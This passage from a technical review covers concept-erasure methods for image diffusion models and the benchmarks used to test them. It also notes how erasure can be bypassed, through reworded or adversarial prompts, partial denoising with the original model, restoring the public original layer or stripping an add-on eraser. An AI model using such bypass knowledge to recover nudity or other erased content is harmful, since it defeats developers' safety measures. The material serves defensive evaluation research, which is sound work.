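The methods described so far train the model towards a set prediction at each step. *FlowErase-RL* (May 2026) scores only the finished picture. It uses group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning first developed for language models. The model draws several pictures from one prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to above-average scores.

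For nudity, the reward is a detector's "neutral" score, minus twice its "sensitive" score, plus the CLIP similarity between the picture and a version of the prompt without nudity. For objects and styles, the reward is the CLIP similarity alone. A separate reward for harmless prompts is higher for pictures that match their prompt and resemble a stored reference picture. The program chooses between the two rewards at random for each batch, and makes the harmless-prompt reward more likely when erasure is going well.

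On FLUX.1 Schnell, a faster version of FLUX.1, EraseAnything++ reduced the number of exposed body parts from 602 to 53, compared with 419 for ESD and 360 for the earlier EraseAnything. The FID improved slightly, from 21.98 to 21.27. The CLIP score also rose, but that is weak evidence of quality because the reward trains the model to raise it. Most kinds of exposure nearly vanished, but detections of male genitalia, the category a developer would least like to see grow, rose from 4 to 11.

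The method performs worse outside this setting. Erasing ten objects at once raised the FID from 43.55 to 75.07. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, exposed body parts fell from 743 to 29, but the FID rose from 34.86 to 56.38. The paper attributes this to the smaller model being easier to disturb in every respect.

### On-policy distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to copy a teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own images during training, and at each step the teacher provides the output it would have produced from the same point. *FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) uses this method to erase many concepts together.

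They first trained twelve teachers with FlowErase-RL, one each for nudity, Van Gogh and ten objects. They then trained a single LoRA on all twelve, plus a thirteenth teacher, the unedited model, which supervised it on ordinary COCO captions. They gave more training time to concepts that proved harder to erase. This mattered most for nudity, because COCO is full of people and the unedited model's supervision kept counteracting the erasure. With this adjustment, the number of exposed body parts fell to 11.0% of the original, compared with 32.6% without it.

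The student left 66 exposed body parts at an FID of 21.11, compared with 168 at an FID of 64.74 when Sun and colleagues used FlowErase-RL to erase all twelve concepts directly. However, the developer has to train twelve teacher models first, and the student can't do much better than its teachers. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the teachers came from ESD, the student left 356 exposed body parts and the ESD teacher left 357. The tests on objects also omit objects that the developer wanted to keep, so damage to those most similar to the erased ones could have gone unnoticed.

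Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, published in November, needs no specially trained teachers. The student draws from a prompt such as "a photo of a cat", and a frozen copy of the original, given "a photo of a dog", provides the correct next step from each latent the student reaches:

$$\sum_j \tfrac{1}{2} \left\| \mu_\theta(z_j, c_{\text{target}}) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(z_j, c_{\text{anchor}}) \right\|^2$$

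Here $\mu$ is the latent after the next denoising step. For harmless prompts, the student and the frozen copy receive the same text, which preserves the original behaviour.

This method resembles concept ablation but trains on different latents. Concept ablation gets its latents by adding noise to a fixed set of anchor images. When the edited model generates an image, its denoising path can leave the region this set covers, and errors accumulate. In measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zheng and colleagues found that concept ablation's error grew with distance from the original path, while their own method's error stayed small.

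The paper presents training on the wrong latents as the general weakness of earlier methods. But ESD, which the paper left out of its measurement, already takes its latents from the model being trained. ESD's poor results probably have more to do with its negative-guidance target.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, OPSD-Erase reduced the share of unsafe images on I2P from 34.69% to 0.54%, while FID rose only from 27.18 to 27.23. Tests on Z-Image, a recent rectified-flow model, show more clearly how a method can seem to succeed by breaking the model. GenEval measures whether images contain what the prompt describes, and higher scores are better.

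| Erased from Z-Image | Method | Target still present | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | None | 10.63% | 61.21 |
| | ESD-style | 1.83% | 54.05 |
| | OPSD-Erase | 1.07% | 59.05 |
| Seven kinds of harm | None | 12.2% | 61.21 |
| | ESD-style | 1.3% | 14.48 |
| | OPSD-Erase | 4.1% | 55.23 |
| Ten everyday objects | None | 96.7% | 61.21 |
| | ESD-style | 20.4% | 15.24 |
| | OPSD-Erase | 0.0% | 60.07 |

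The ESD-style model has the lowest rate for the seven harms, but it can no longer follow most prompts. OPSD-Erase also worked when the researchers erased the ten objects one at a time. After the tenth update, none of them had returned, and the GenEval score was 61.58.

The everyday objects make this a demanding test because a model's training data usually contains far more cats than nudes. These objects also had obvious replacements, such as a dog for a cat or milk for wine. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen replacement can teach the model something unnatural or biased. Training takes more computation than simpler methods because the student has to keep generating new images. The tests cover only text prompts, not image editing or other inputs.

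### Replacing one layer in frontier models

Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, avoid training the large network at all. Modern image models have a small layer that converts the text encoder's output before the main network receives it. Their method, BLOCK, replaces this layer:

1. The program runs 17,600 prompts through the text encoder and the layer, and records the inputs and outputs.
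2. It trains a substitute, a transcoder, to imitate the layer. The transcoder expands each input into a long list of features, keeps the 32 strongest and computes the output from these.
3. It finds the features that are active for the target's name.
4. It rewrites their output weights so that the name produces what an empty token would produce.

BLOCK uses an idea similar to SAeUron's but changes the model itself. Training the transcoder takes between 11 minutes and 1 hour 41 minutes, depending on the model. After that, removing each concept takes about a second or less. The new layer adds 0.17 to 0.60 seconds to the time needed to generate each image.

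BLOCK acts before image generation starts, so it also works on autoregressive image models, which have no denoising steps. These models predict an image piece by piece. Infinity, the one tested, predicts a coarse version first and then finer ones. On Infinity-8B, the erased object was absent from 90.2% of images, while a classifier still recognised other objects in 95.7%, compared with 96.4% before the edit. On FLUX.1-dev, BLOCK reduced the number of exposed body parts on I2P from 605 to 153, with an FID of 22.78.

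Kumar and colleagues report that 88.6% of FLUX images no longer showed the unwanted style after erasure, but this figure overstates the effect. Their classifier recognised the requested style in only 31.8% of the unedited model's images, so a method that did nothing would score about 68%. UCE scored 67.4%, so it had no measurable effect. For objects on Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE removed more than BLOCK (84.5% against 68.0%), but it also impaired the generation of other objects more.

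Kumar and colleagues say the new layer cannot be removed, even by users who have the weights. That holds only if the original layer is secret, but anyone can download the original FLUX.1-dev and copy its layer back.

### What developers do before release

If the unedited model is already public, users can get around any method in this section by using that model instead. Fine-tuning protects much better if the developer does it before release, because users must then retrain the concept themselves. Zheng and colleagues exclude such retraining from the attacks they consider, since it can in principle restore anything.

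Developers publish less detail about their own work than researchers do. Gandikota and colleagues found exposed body parts in 417 I2P images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, down from 796 with version 1.4. Black Forest Labs tested its own fine-tuning of FLUX.2 with different tests from the ones above, so its results can't be compared directly with those for FlowErase-RL or OPSD-Erase.

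## Testing whether the concept is gone: I2P and Six-CD

To test concept erasure, researchers need prompts that make the unedited model generate the target concept, and a way to check whether the concept still appears after erasure. For nudity and violence, most researchers take the prompts from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) and check the images with two classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet. A flaw in I2P or either classifier affects a large share of the published results.

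### Collecting the I2P prompts

Schramowski and colleagues first tried prompts from a collection for testing language models, but Stable Diffusion mostly turned them into pictures of random letters. So in September and October 2022 they gathered prompts that people had written for image generation, using Lexica, a searchable gallery of pictures and prompts from Stable Diffusion's official Discord server.

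I2P's prompts come from searches for 26 words and phrases in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The self-harm searches included "suicide" and "eating disorder", while the hate category used only the word "hate". Each search contributed the prompts behind its top 250 pictures. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts, averaging 20 tokens.

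Lexica ranks pictures by how closely they match the search phrase in CLIP's representation, so prompts entered I2P because of what their pictures looked like, not how they were worded. This explains why only 1.5% of the prompts are toxic as text, and it makes I2P a good test of whether a model produces unsafe images from prompts that don't sound unsafe. It also means that many of the prompts are harmless. For each prompt, the dataset gives the share of ten Stable Diffusion images that the classifiers flagged, and it labels the prompt "hard" if they flagged at least half.

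### Q16 and its false alarms

Q16 detects inappropriate images in general. It comes from Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, and its name refers to a question on a standard form for documenting datasets, which asks whether the data might offend, threaten or cause anxiety. The classifier uses CLIP to compare an image $x$ with two vectors $z$, one for "positive" and one for "negative":

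$$\text{Sim}(x, z) = \frac{E(x) \cdot z}{\|E(x)\|\, \|z\|}$$

Q16 encodes the image with CLIP's image encoder, $E$, and flags it if the result is more similar to the negative vector than to the positive one. The two vectors start as encodings of the sentences "This image is about something positive" and "This image is about something negative". Training then adjusts them to fit labelled examples, without changing CLIP.

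The examples come from a database of 2,941 images that 2,716 people in the United States rated from 1 (immoral) to 5 (praiseworthy). The 962 images with an average rating below 2.5 were the negative examples, and the 712 with an average above 3.5 were the positive ones. Q16 classified 96.3% of held-out images correctly, but this figure excludes the 1,267 images with averages in between, which are the hardest to judge.

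Q16 was built to find everything a person might need to check, even if that meant many false alarms. It flagged 40,501 of the about 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The largest groups were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, but there were also hundreds of ticks and spiders. Flagging this broadly is useful for reviewing a dataset by hand, but less useful for measuring erasure, because nobody checks the flagged images.

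In the Safe Latent Diffusion paper, Schramowski and colleagues put the false-positive rate at roughly the rate left under their strongest setting, which is 9%. (One sentence in the paper calls these errors false negatives, but the context shows that it means false positives.) If the classifiers catch every unsafe image and wrongly flag 9% of the safe ones, the observed rate $r$ depends on the true rate $u$ as follows:

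$$r = u + 0.09\,(1 - u)$$

The 39% observed for the unmodified model then corresponds to a true rate of 33%, and the 13% observed for SLD's Strong setting corresponds to 4.4%. By this estimate, the Strong setting removes 87% of the inappropriate images, compared with 67% from the raw figures. The same calculation gives a true rate of zero for the Max setting, so the test could not show that another method was better than Max. The estimate is rough because Q16 also misses some unsafe images.

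Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, measured both kinds of error on about 10,000 images that they had labelled by hand. Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the images in that category that were not hateful. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of unsafe images a classifier finds with the share of flagged images that are unsafe, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Q16 scored 0.784 for shocking images but only 0.475 for harassment. Q16 and NudeNet together scored 0.665. The labels are uncertain, because the annotators agreed only moderately.

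### NudeNet and its settings

Q16's training images include almost no nudity, so researchers also use NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. In the I2P tests, Schramowski and colleagues counted an image as inappropriate if Q16 flagged it or NudeNet detected exposed genitalia.

Later researchers chose other settings. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) counts genitalia, the anus and female breasts, at a confidence of at least 0.7. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.45 and includes male chests. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses 0.6 and also counts feet, armpits and bellies, so a fully dressed person with bare feet can count as nude. Even the totals for the unmodified Stable Diffusion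 1.4 on I2P differ, from 646 exposed body parts in *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) to 796 in ESD's original tests. Totals from different papers are comparable only if their settings match.

NudeNet was trained on real photographs and does worse on generated images. In tests by Qu and colleagues, its F1 for sexual content was 0.650 on real images and 0.596 on generated ones, and it often missed nudity in an artistic style. To check whether style was the cause, they took correctly classified photographs and used Stable Diffusion to turn them into oil paintings. The accuracy of the classifiers they tested generally fell as the effect got stronger. This matters for I2P because many of its prompts ask for digital art or a painter's style.

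On newer models, false alarms seem to be the larger problem. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) erased nudity by fine-tuning only the text encoder, then looked at the FLUX.1-dev images that NudeNet still flagged. Their examples show clothed people whose shoulders, midriffs and upper chests had triggered NudeNet. They then gave the same images to LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to rate safety. For one set of prompts on the unmodified FLUX.1-dev, NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the images and LlavaGuard 11.5%. LlavaGuard can make mistakes too, so the true rate may lie between the two. Farashah and colleagues suspect that FLUX's sharper, more realistic skin triggers NudeNet. If they are right, many of the 605 exposed body parts that several papers report for FLUX.1-dev on I2P were not objectionably exposed.

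Such errors also skew comparisons between methods. *ASCG* (2026) points out that a detector that confuses swimwear with harmful nudity rewards methods that suppress too much. A method that also blocks swimwear will score better than one that allows it.

Incoherent images can also pass as safe, so Kil and colleagues label each image as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or not relevant to the subject, and count only the first two as acceptable. On self-harm prompts, SLD's Max setting reduced the share of images flagged by the older classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet, from 40% to 7%. But Kil and colleagues found only 5% of the SLD images acceptable, compared with 43% for the unmodified model. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because Kil and colleagues used only 60 prompts, chosen for their toxicity. Still, the most likely explanation for such a large gap is that most of the SLD images had lost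 their subject.

Newer studies increasingly use vision-language models as judges, alone or alongside NudeNet. Researchers must also choose how to turn these models' outputs into a classification. For example, *VisualErase* (2026) counts an image as nude only if LlavaGuard's answers to two questions exceed set thresholds and either LlavaGuard or NudeNet has especially high confidence. It derives those thresholds from just 83 labelled images.

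### Prompts that rarely produce anything unsafe

Ren and colleagues define the effectiveness of a prompt as $n/N$, where $N$ is the number of images generated from it with different starting noise and $n$ is the number that a detector flags (for example, as nude). They call prompts with low effectiveness ineffective. Most I2P prompts are ineffective, particularly those for nudity.

If one image is generated for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts, as is usual, the 646 exposed body parts detected appear in at most 14% of the images, and in fewer if some images contain several. The remaining images, at least 86%, can't show whether an erasure worked, because there was nothing to remove. *SafeDiffusion-R1* nevertheless treats the 646 detections as confirmation that the prompts reliably trigger nudity.

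Ineffective prompts also make it harder to compare concepts. Suppose a method removes 80% of the unwanted images. On nudity prompts with an effectiveness of 1/5, the detection rate (the share of images in which a detector finds the target) falls from 20% to 4%. On celebrity prompts that always work, it falls from 100% to 20%. The method did equally well on both, but a developer who compares only the final rates might conclude that nudity is nearly solved and celebrities need more work. Dividing the rate after erasure by the rate before erasure avoids this mistake, but the nudity result still depends on far fewer informative images.

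One reason to keep some ineffective prompts is that people really wrote them. A test of only the most effective prompts might miss an innocent request that gives the user a nude picture one time in five.

### What Six-CD contains

*Six-CD* covers six categories of concepts. Ren and colleagues call harm and nudity general concepts, because they concern all users. The other four are specific concepts, most of which matter to one person or company.

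| Category | Contents | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 6,326 prompts | Q16 |
| Nudity | 4,518 prompts | NudeNet |
| Celebrities | 94 people | A face-recognition program |
| Copyrighted characters | 100 characters | A purpose-trained classifier |
| Objects | 10 ImageNet classes | A purpose-trained classifier |
| Art styles | 10 styles | CLIP similarity |

Each prompt for a specific concept is the concept's name inserted into one of four templates for its category. All the celebrities are people whom Stable Diffusion can draw and the face-recognition program can identify.

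The general prompts come from I2P and three other collections, most of which don't distinguish nudity from other unsafe content. Ren and colleagues therefore generated images from the prompts and put a prompt in the nudity category if NudeNet flagged its images, or in the harm category if only Q16 did.

Six-CD also includes two smaller sets, Harm-EF (991 prompts) and nudity-EF (1,539 prompts), which contain only prompts with an effectiveness of 4/5 or 5/5. Across nine methods, results on these subsets correlated with results on the full sets at 0.977 for harm and 0.984 for nudity. The subsets are therefore good enough for ranking methods, though individual results can shift. For SEGA, a guidance method, 39% of nudity remained on the full set and 58% on the subset.

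The paper labels the figures in this comparison as the percentage removed, but they appear to be the percentage remaining. For example, UCE's figure for nudity-EF is 12.3, and the appendix shows that UCE reduced the detection rate from 81.0% to 10.5%, so 13% of the nudity remained. SLD's figure for nudity, 16.3, fits neither reading because the appendix implies that about half remained, so its true result is uncertain.

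Using the same detectors to choose the prompts and score the methods can penalize a method for the detectors' mistakes. For example, a prompt for a soldier in a gas mask could enter harm-EF because Q16 flags every picture of it. A method that removed all real violence would still generate the gas mask, and the test would count the image as a failure.

### What the ten methods removed

Ren and colleagues ran ten methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Five were negative prompts, SLD, ESD, UCE and MACE. The others were SEGA, which steers generation as SLD does; EMCID, which computes new weights from a formula as UCE does; and SPM, SDD and FMN, which rely on fine-tuning. The table gives detection rates from the appendix and, for art styles, the CLIP similarity between image and style. Lower values are better throughout.

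| Method | Harm | Nudity | Celebrities | Characters | Objects | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 81% | 94% | 97% | 93% | 0.314 |
| Negative prompt | 45% | 21% | 24% | 18% | 45% | 0.276 |
| SLD | 31% | 42% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 0.228 |
| SEGA | 17% | 54% | 87% | 93% | 89% | 0.311 |
| ESD | 51% | 12% | 2% | 1% | 8% | 0.224 |
| SPM | 77% | 80% | 4% | 12% | 50% | 0.306 |
| SDD | 20% | 4% | 25% | 4% | 17% | 0.279 |
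| FMN | 72% | 80% | 31% | 14% | 70% | 0.283 |
| UCE | 54% | 11% | 0% | 2% | 10% | 0.249 |
| MACE | 27% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 7% | 0.267 |
| EMCID | 77% | 81% | 34% | 29% | 62% | 0.314 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that general concepts are harder to remove than specific ones. Eight of the ten methods, all but SDD and SEGA, do have their highest detection rate in harm or nudity. However, the paper's text overstates one example. It says around 55% of the images are still harmful after ESD or MACE, but the appendix gives 51% for ESD and 27% for MACE.

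Six-CD attributes the difficulty of erasing general concepts to the variety of the prompts. An erasure method can locate the name "Mickey Mouse", but a prompt can describe violence in countless ways, and a developer can list only a few of them. This explanation is plausible, but it should also apply to nudity, which SDD and MACE both reduced to 4%. The difficulty is clearer for harm than for general concepts as a group. Harm includes hate, suicide, humiliation and blood, which have little in common visually. Some of the harm that Q16 still detects after erasure is probably false alarms.

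Across the ten methods, results for celebrities and characters correlate at 0.94, so a developer who has tested a method on one can largely predict its results on the other. The correlation between harm and nudity is only 0.65. For example, SEGA has the lowest detection rate for harm but leaves more than half of the nudity.

The results for each specific category are averages over just five concepts. The published margins of error, at most 2.6 percentage points, seem to account for the number of images but not for which five concepts were chosen. Testing five other celebrities, for example, could give noticeably different averages.

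The figures for art styles are the weakest because they are CLIP similarities, such as 0.249, rather than shares of images, and no fixed value marks a style as gone. The score can also fall because the picture has deteriorated. Ren and colleagues rescale the similarities for their charts so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, which makes styles look comparable with the other categories when they are not. They acknowledge the limitation. *Beyond Text Prompts* and several other recent studies instead use classifiers trained to recognise styles.

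### Removing a hundred concepts at once

A company that wants to protect copyrighted characters has to remove many of them from the same model. Ren and colleagues tested this with celebrities and characters. Beyond 50 concepts, SLD and negative prompts lowered the detection rate by 20% or less. Both methods put all the names into one text, and CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, so the end of a long list never reaches the image model. The model then makes a single prediction for all the names that do fit.

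On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the detection rate for characters with a negative prompt rose from 21% to 81% as the number of characters to remove grew from one to 100. With SLD it rose from 8% to 75%, and with UCE it stayed at about 1%. SEGA makes a separate prediction for each concept instead of listing them all in one long text, but it took 170 seconds per image with 50 concepts and ran out of memory with 100.

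The two methods that removed many concepts best both compute cross-attention weights directly from a formula, as UCE and MACE do. Ren and colleagues suggest that changes for different concepts are easier to combine in these linear layers than elsewhere in the network. The cost of preparing the model differs enormously as well:

| Method | One concept | 100 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9 seconds | 48 seconds |
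| MACE | 1.8 minutes | 64 minutes |
| EMCID | 1.2 minutes | 113 minutes |
| ESD | 69 minutes | 67 minutes |
| SPM | 2.5 hours | 254 hours |

UCE is fast and has a low detection rate, but its image quality deteriorates when it erases a hundred concepts. Only EMCID and SPM kept the FID steady.

### Measuring what happens to the rest of the prompt

If a prompt asks for Mickey Mouse eating a burger, a Mickey Mouse detector can be used to check whether he was erased, but not whether the burger is still in the picture. Ren and colleagues call a method's ability to keep such harmless content in-prompt retainability. They measure it with their Dual-Version Dataset, which contains each prompt with and without the target concept. They removed the unsafe words by hand for general concepts and used ChatGPT to write templates for specific ones, such as "{celebrity} is dancing in the rain".

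The edited model $G$ draws a picture from the version with the target, $p_{\text{target}}$, and CLIP compares this picture with the harmless version, $p_{\text{benign}}$. The cosine similarity between the two is the in-prompt CLIP score:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \cos\!\left( E_{\text{image}}(G(p_{\text{target}})),\ E_{\text{text}}(p_{\text{benign}}) \right)$$

For "Mickey Mouse is dancing in the rain", the harmless version is "dancing in the rain". Suppose that CLIP's vectors had only three numbers, standing for dancing, rain and Mickey Mouse. The harmless prompt would then be (1, 1, 0), and three possible pictures would score as follows:

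| Picture from the edited model | Vector | In-prompt score |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else dancing in the rain | (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Mickey Mouse dancing in the rain | (1, 1, 1) | 0.82 |
| An empty street in the rain | (0, 1, 0) | 0.71 |

The first picture is what the developer wants. The last is a silent alteration, and it correctly scores well below the first. But the middle picture, in which the erasure failed completely, scores higher than the empty street. Because a method that does nothing can get a good in-prompt score, the score is useful only together with the detection rate. Real CLIP scores are much lower and closer together, mostly between 0.23 and 0.33.

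To check the CLIP score, Ren and colleagues showed 15 people 50 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same harmless prompt by two different methods. The participants chose the picture that fitted the prompt better, and their choice agreed with the score in 87% of cases. Agreement rose to 95% when the scores differed by more than 0.03, so smaller differences are less reliable.

The out-prompt CLIP score measures how well the edited model follows prompts that never mention the target. In-prompt scores were lower for every method and category. The first comparison used different prompts for the two scores, so Ren and colleagues repeated it with the harmless versions from their dataset. In-prompt scores were still lower in almost all cases.

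Six-CD interprets the gap between out-prompt and in-prompt scores as damage from erasure, but part of it would exist without erasure. Even with an unedited model, a picture of Mickey Mouse dancing in the rain matches "dancing in the rain" less well than a picture without him. On DPO-Diffusion, another model tested in the paper, NudeNet still found nudity in 89% of images after EMCID was applied, yet EMCID's score fell from 0.332 out-prompt to 0.293 in-prompt. SDD, which left nudity in only 8% of images, fell from 0.319 to 0.263. If EMCID's drop of 0.039 comes mostly from the prompts, erasure accounts for only about 0.02 of SDD's drop of 0.056. Comparing each method's in-prompt score with that of the unedited model would separate the two effects.

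MACE lost the most on both scores, although it was among the best at removing concepts. Ren and colleagues suspect the losses come from its image-segmentation tool, which marks the part of the picture that contains the target. Training then concentrates on that part and can neglect the rest. MACE doesn't use segmentation for art styles, which fill the whole picture, and it scored well on those. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since erasing a style differs from erasing an object in other ways.

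### How well the tests carry over to newer models

Ren and colleagues also ran five of the methods on Stable Diffusion 3, with these detection rates:

| Method | Harm | Nudity | Celebrities | Characters | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 17% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Negative prompt | 47% | 7% | 14% | 71% | 79% |
| SLD | 50% | 11% | 14% | 96% | 93% |
| ESD | 63% | 14% | 39% | 100% | 64% |
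| SPM | 63% | 18% | 14% | 100% | 39% |
| SDD | 64% | 13% | 68% | 32% | 21% |

They describe the pattern as similar to that of the older model, which is true for harm but not for characters. ESD reduced the detection rate for characters to 1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but made no difference on the newer model, so specific concepts are no longer easy to remove. The evidence is thin, however. After erasure, every rate for celebrities, characters and objects is a multiple of 1/28, which suggests that each comes from as few as 28 images. The test also omits UCE and MACE, so it can't confirm that formula-based edits do best with many concepts on newer models.

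The nudity prompts produced nudity in 81% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 17% on Stable Diffusion 3, so prompts that are effective on one model can be ineffective on the next. The nudity prompts were still around three times as effective as I2P on Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL. Kil and colleagues found that the unmodified FLUX.1-dev already gave an acceptable image for 92% of their sexual I2P prompts, which leaves little for an erasure method to improve.

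Researchers still use the prompts to test other model architectures. *EAR* (2025), for example, uses the 1,539 nudity prompts to test erasure on Janus-Pro 7B, an autoregressive model. Before relying on such a test, a developer should remeasure the prompts' effectiveness by running them several times on the unedited model.

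## Testing whether it stays gone under other wordings

Six-CD's prompts for characters, celebrities and objects all contain the target's name. People also ask for things without naming them, so a model can pass such a test and still draw the target for many users. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by erasing ten everyday objects, one per model, and trying two kinds of prompts on each. The simple prompts were "A photo of" followed by the object's name. The others were 50 descriptions per object written by ChatGPT, many of which avoid the name. One for "airplane" asks for a black stealth bomber flying low over a desert.

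| Method | Target found with simple prompts | Target found with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 87.9% |
| ESD | 17.1% | 39.9% |
| UCE | 17.1% | 42.4% |
| Receler | 14.9% | 17.6% |

The descriptions worked slightly less well than the simple prompts on the original model, so the increases for ESD and UCE reflect a weakness in the erasure. The increases vary a lot between objects. With UCE, switching to descriptions raised the rate for birds from 8.7% to 63.3%, while the rate for cats stayed at about 16%. Huang and colleagues explain that UCE only changes how the model processes particular text, so a model that no longer draws a "car" can still draw a jeep.

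An erased concept can reappear when a prompt is worded differently. *TRCE* reports that existing methods have difficulty with unsafe content that a prompt implies through metaphor. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* also tests translated prompts. According to *AEGIS*, mapping one prompt to a fixed safe target leaves remnants of the wider class of concepts. Someone who deliberately searches for prompts can often recover an erased concept.

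### Unlinking a name or removing a concept

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of erasure. In guidance-based avoidance, the concept's name steers the model to something else, but the model can still draw the concept. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two, because in both cases the model returns a coherent picture of something else, as it does for a string of random letters.

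To test whether erased models could still produce a concept, Lu and colleagues ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the rest with the erased model. They tested ten objects and three art styles, using a classifier to check whether the concept appeared. Two of the erasure methods are new here. Gradient ascent trains the model to make larger errors on the target. The task vector method trains a copy to generate the target better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

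| Method | Erased model draws everything | Original draws 5 steps | Original draws 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% |

All seven methods look successful in the first column. The other two columns suggest that UCE, RECE and ESD mostly unlink the name from the concept. After ten steps the outline of a church may already be visible, so finishing it takes less knowledge than drawing one from nothing. But all the models started from the same kind of unfinished picture, and some still couldn't complete it.

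A low figure doesn't prove clean removal either, because a model that is damaged overall also fails to complete an image of a church. Unrelated concepts were recognisable in 75.0% of images after UCE, but in only 52.2% after gradient ascent.

Results also depend on the kind of test. The task vector model did well in the testing described above, but when Lu and colleagues covered part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* and had the model fill the gap, it produced a recognisable version of the painting. They therefore recommend using several kinds of test. Their study didn't cover nudity, violence or any newer model.

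Unlinking a character from his name may be enough to stop a children's drawing app from producing him when somebody types the name. It is weaker protection in a product that lets users upload and edit pictures, because a picture can cue the character without the name. A developer who has tested only the name should therefore sign off the model only for prompts that use it.

### Receler: a small eraser with a mask

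Receler, AdvUnlearn and STEREO all use adversarial training. They repeatedly collect inputs that still make the current model draw the target concept, and train the model not to draw it from those inputs.

Receler leaves the original weights alone and trains a small extra network, the eraser, which it inserts after each cross-attention layer. The eraser has only 0.37% as many weights as the denoising network. It learns ESD's training target, which points away from the concept. To protect the rest of the picture, the program uses the cross-attention maps to mark where the target appears, and penalises anything the eraser does elsewhere:

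$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left\| o^l \odot (1 - M) \right\|^2$$

Here $o^l$ is the eraser's output in layer $l$, $L$ is the number of layers, and the mask $M$ is 1 where the target appears and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ denotes multiplication location by location. If the eraser changes an airplane and the sky behind it, only the change to the sky adds to the loss.

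Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately. The eraser alone left the target in 34.9% of images generated from ChatGPT's descriptions. Adding the mask reduced this to 26.3%, adding adversarial training instead reduced it to 20.9%, and using both reduced it to 17.6%. The other nine objects appeared in 82.1% of the images that should have shown them, compared with 87.9% for the original model.

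Receler is weaker on broad concepts. On I2P, it reduced the share of inappropriate images from 48.9% to 27.0%, compared with 31.3% for UCE. Because the eraser is a separate part, anyone who has the weights can remove it.

### AdvUnlearn: training the text encoder

In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) first added adversarial training directly to ESD and found that it damaged ordinary images. Their method, AdvUnlearn, therefore also trains the new model to keep its predictions close to the original's on 243 harmless prompts of the form "a photo of" plus an object. A language model filters out any of these prompts that relate to the concept being erased.

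They also moved the training from the denoising network to the text encoder. The table shows the results for nudity, with the share of adversarial prompts that still worked.

| Method | Part trained | Adversarial prompts that worked | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoising network | 73.2% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Denoising network | 43.5% | 26.48 |
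| AdvUnlearn | Denoising network | 64.8% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.34 |

In the denoising network, the harmless prompts restored image quality but removed most of the added robustness. When applied to the text encoder, plain ESD had the lowest attack success rate, but only because it ruined the model. AdvUnlearn avoided most of that damage, though its CLIP score still fell from 0.311 to 0.290.

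Training takes about 22 hours on one graphics card, at 79 seconds for each of 1,000 iterations. A faster version takes about 3.4 hours but lets 28.9% of the adversarial prompts through.

Kim and Qi point out that a developer can reuse an edited CLIP encoder in other models that use CLIP. When Zhang and colleagues put theirs into Stable Diffusion 1.5, the success rate fell from 95.7% to 16.2%. In DreamShaper, which is less closely related, it only fell from 90.1% to 61.3%, so the encoder needs to be tested in each new model.

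### STEREO: searching first, erasing once

Repeated rounds of adversarial training can degrade a model, because it has to resist a growing list of prompts while still drawing everything else. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) splits the process into two stages. The first alternates between erasing the concept and collecting prompts that bring it back, then keeps the prompts and discards the damaged model. The second fine-tunes the original model once, using all the collected prompts.

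The training target in the second stage builds on a formula for combining several prompts:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + \sum_j \eta_j \left( \epsilon_\theta(z_t, p_j) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) \right)$$

The weight $\eta_j$ is positive for prompts the model should follow and negative for those it should avoid. STEREO steers towards an anchor concept and away from the collected prompts. The anchor is meant to protect harmless content, so STEREO doesn't need a separate list of prompts, which AdvUnlearn does need.

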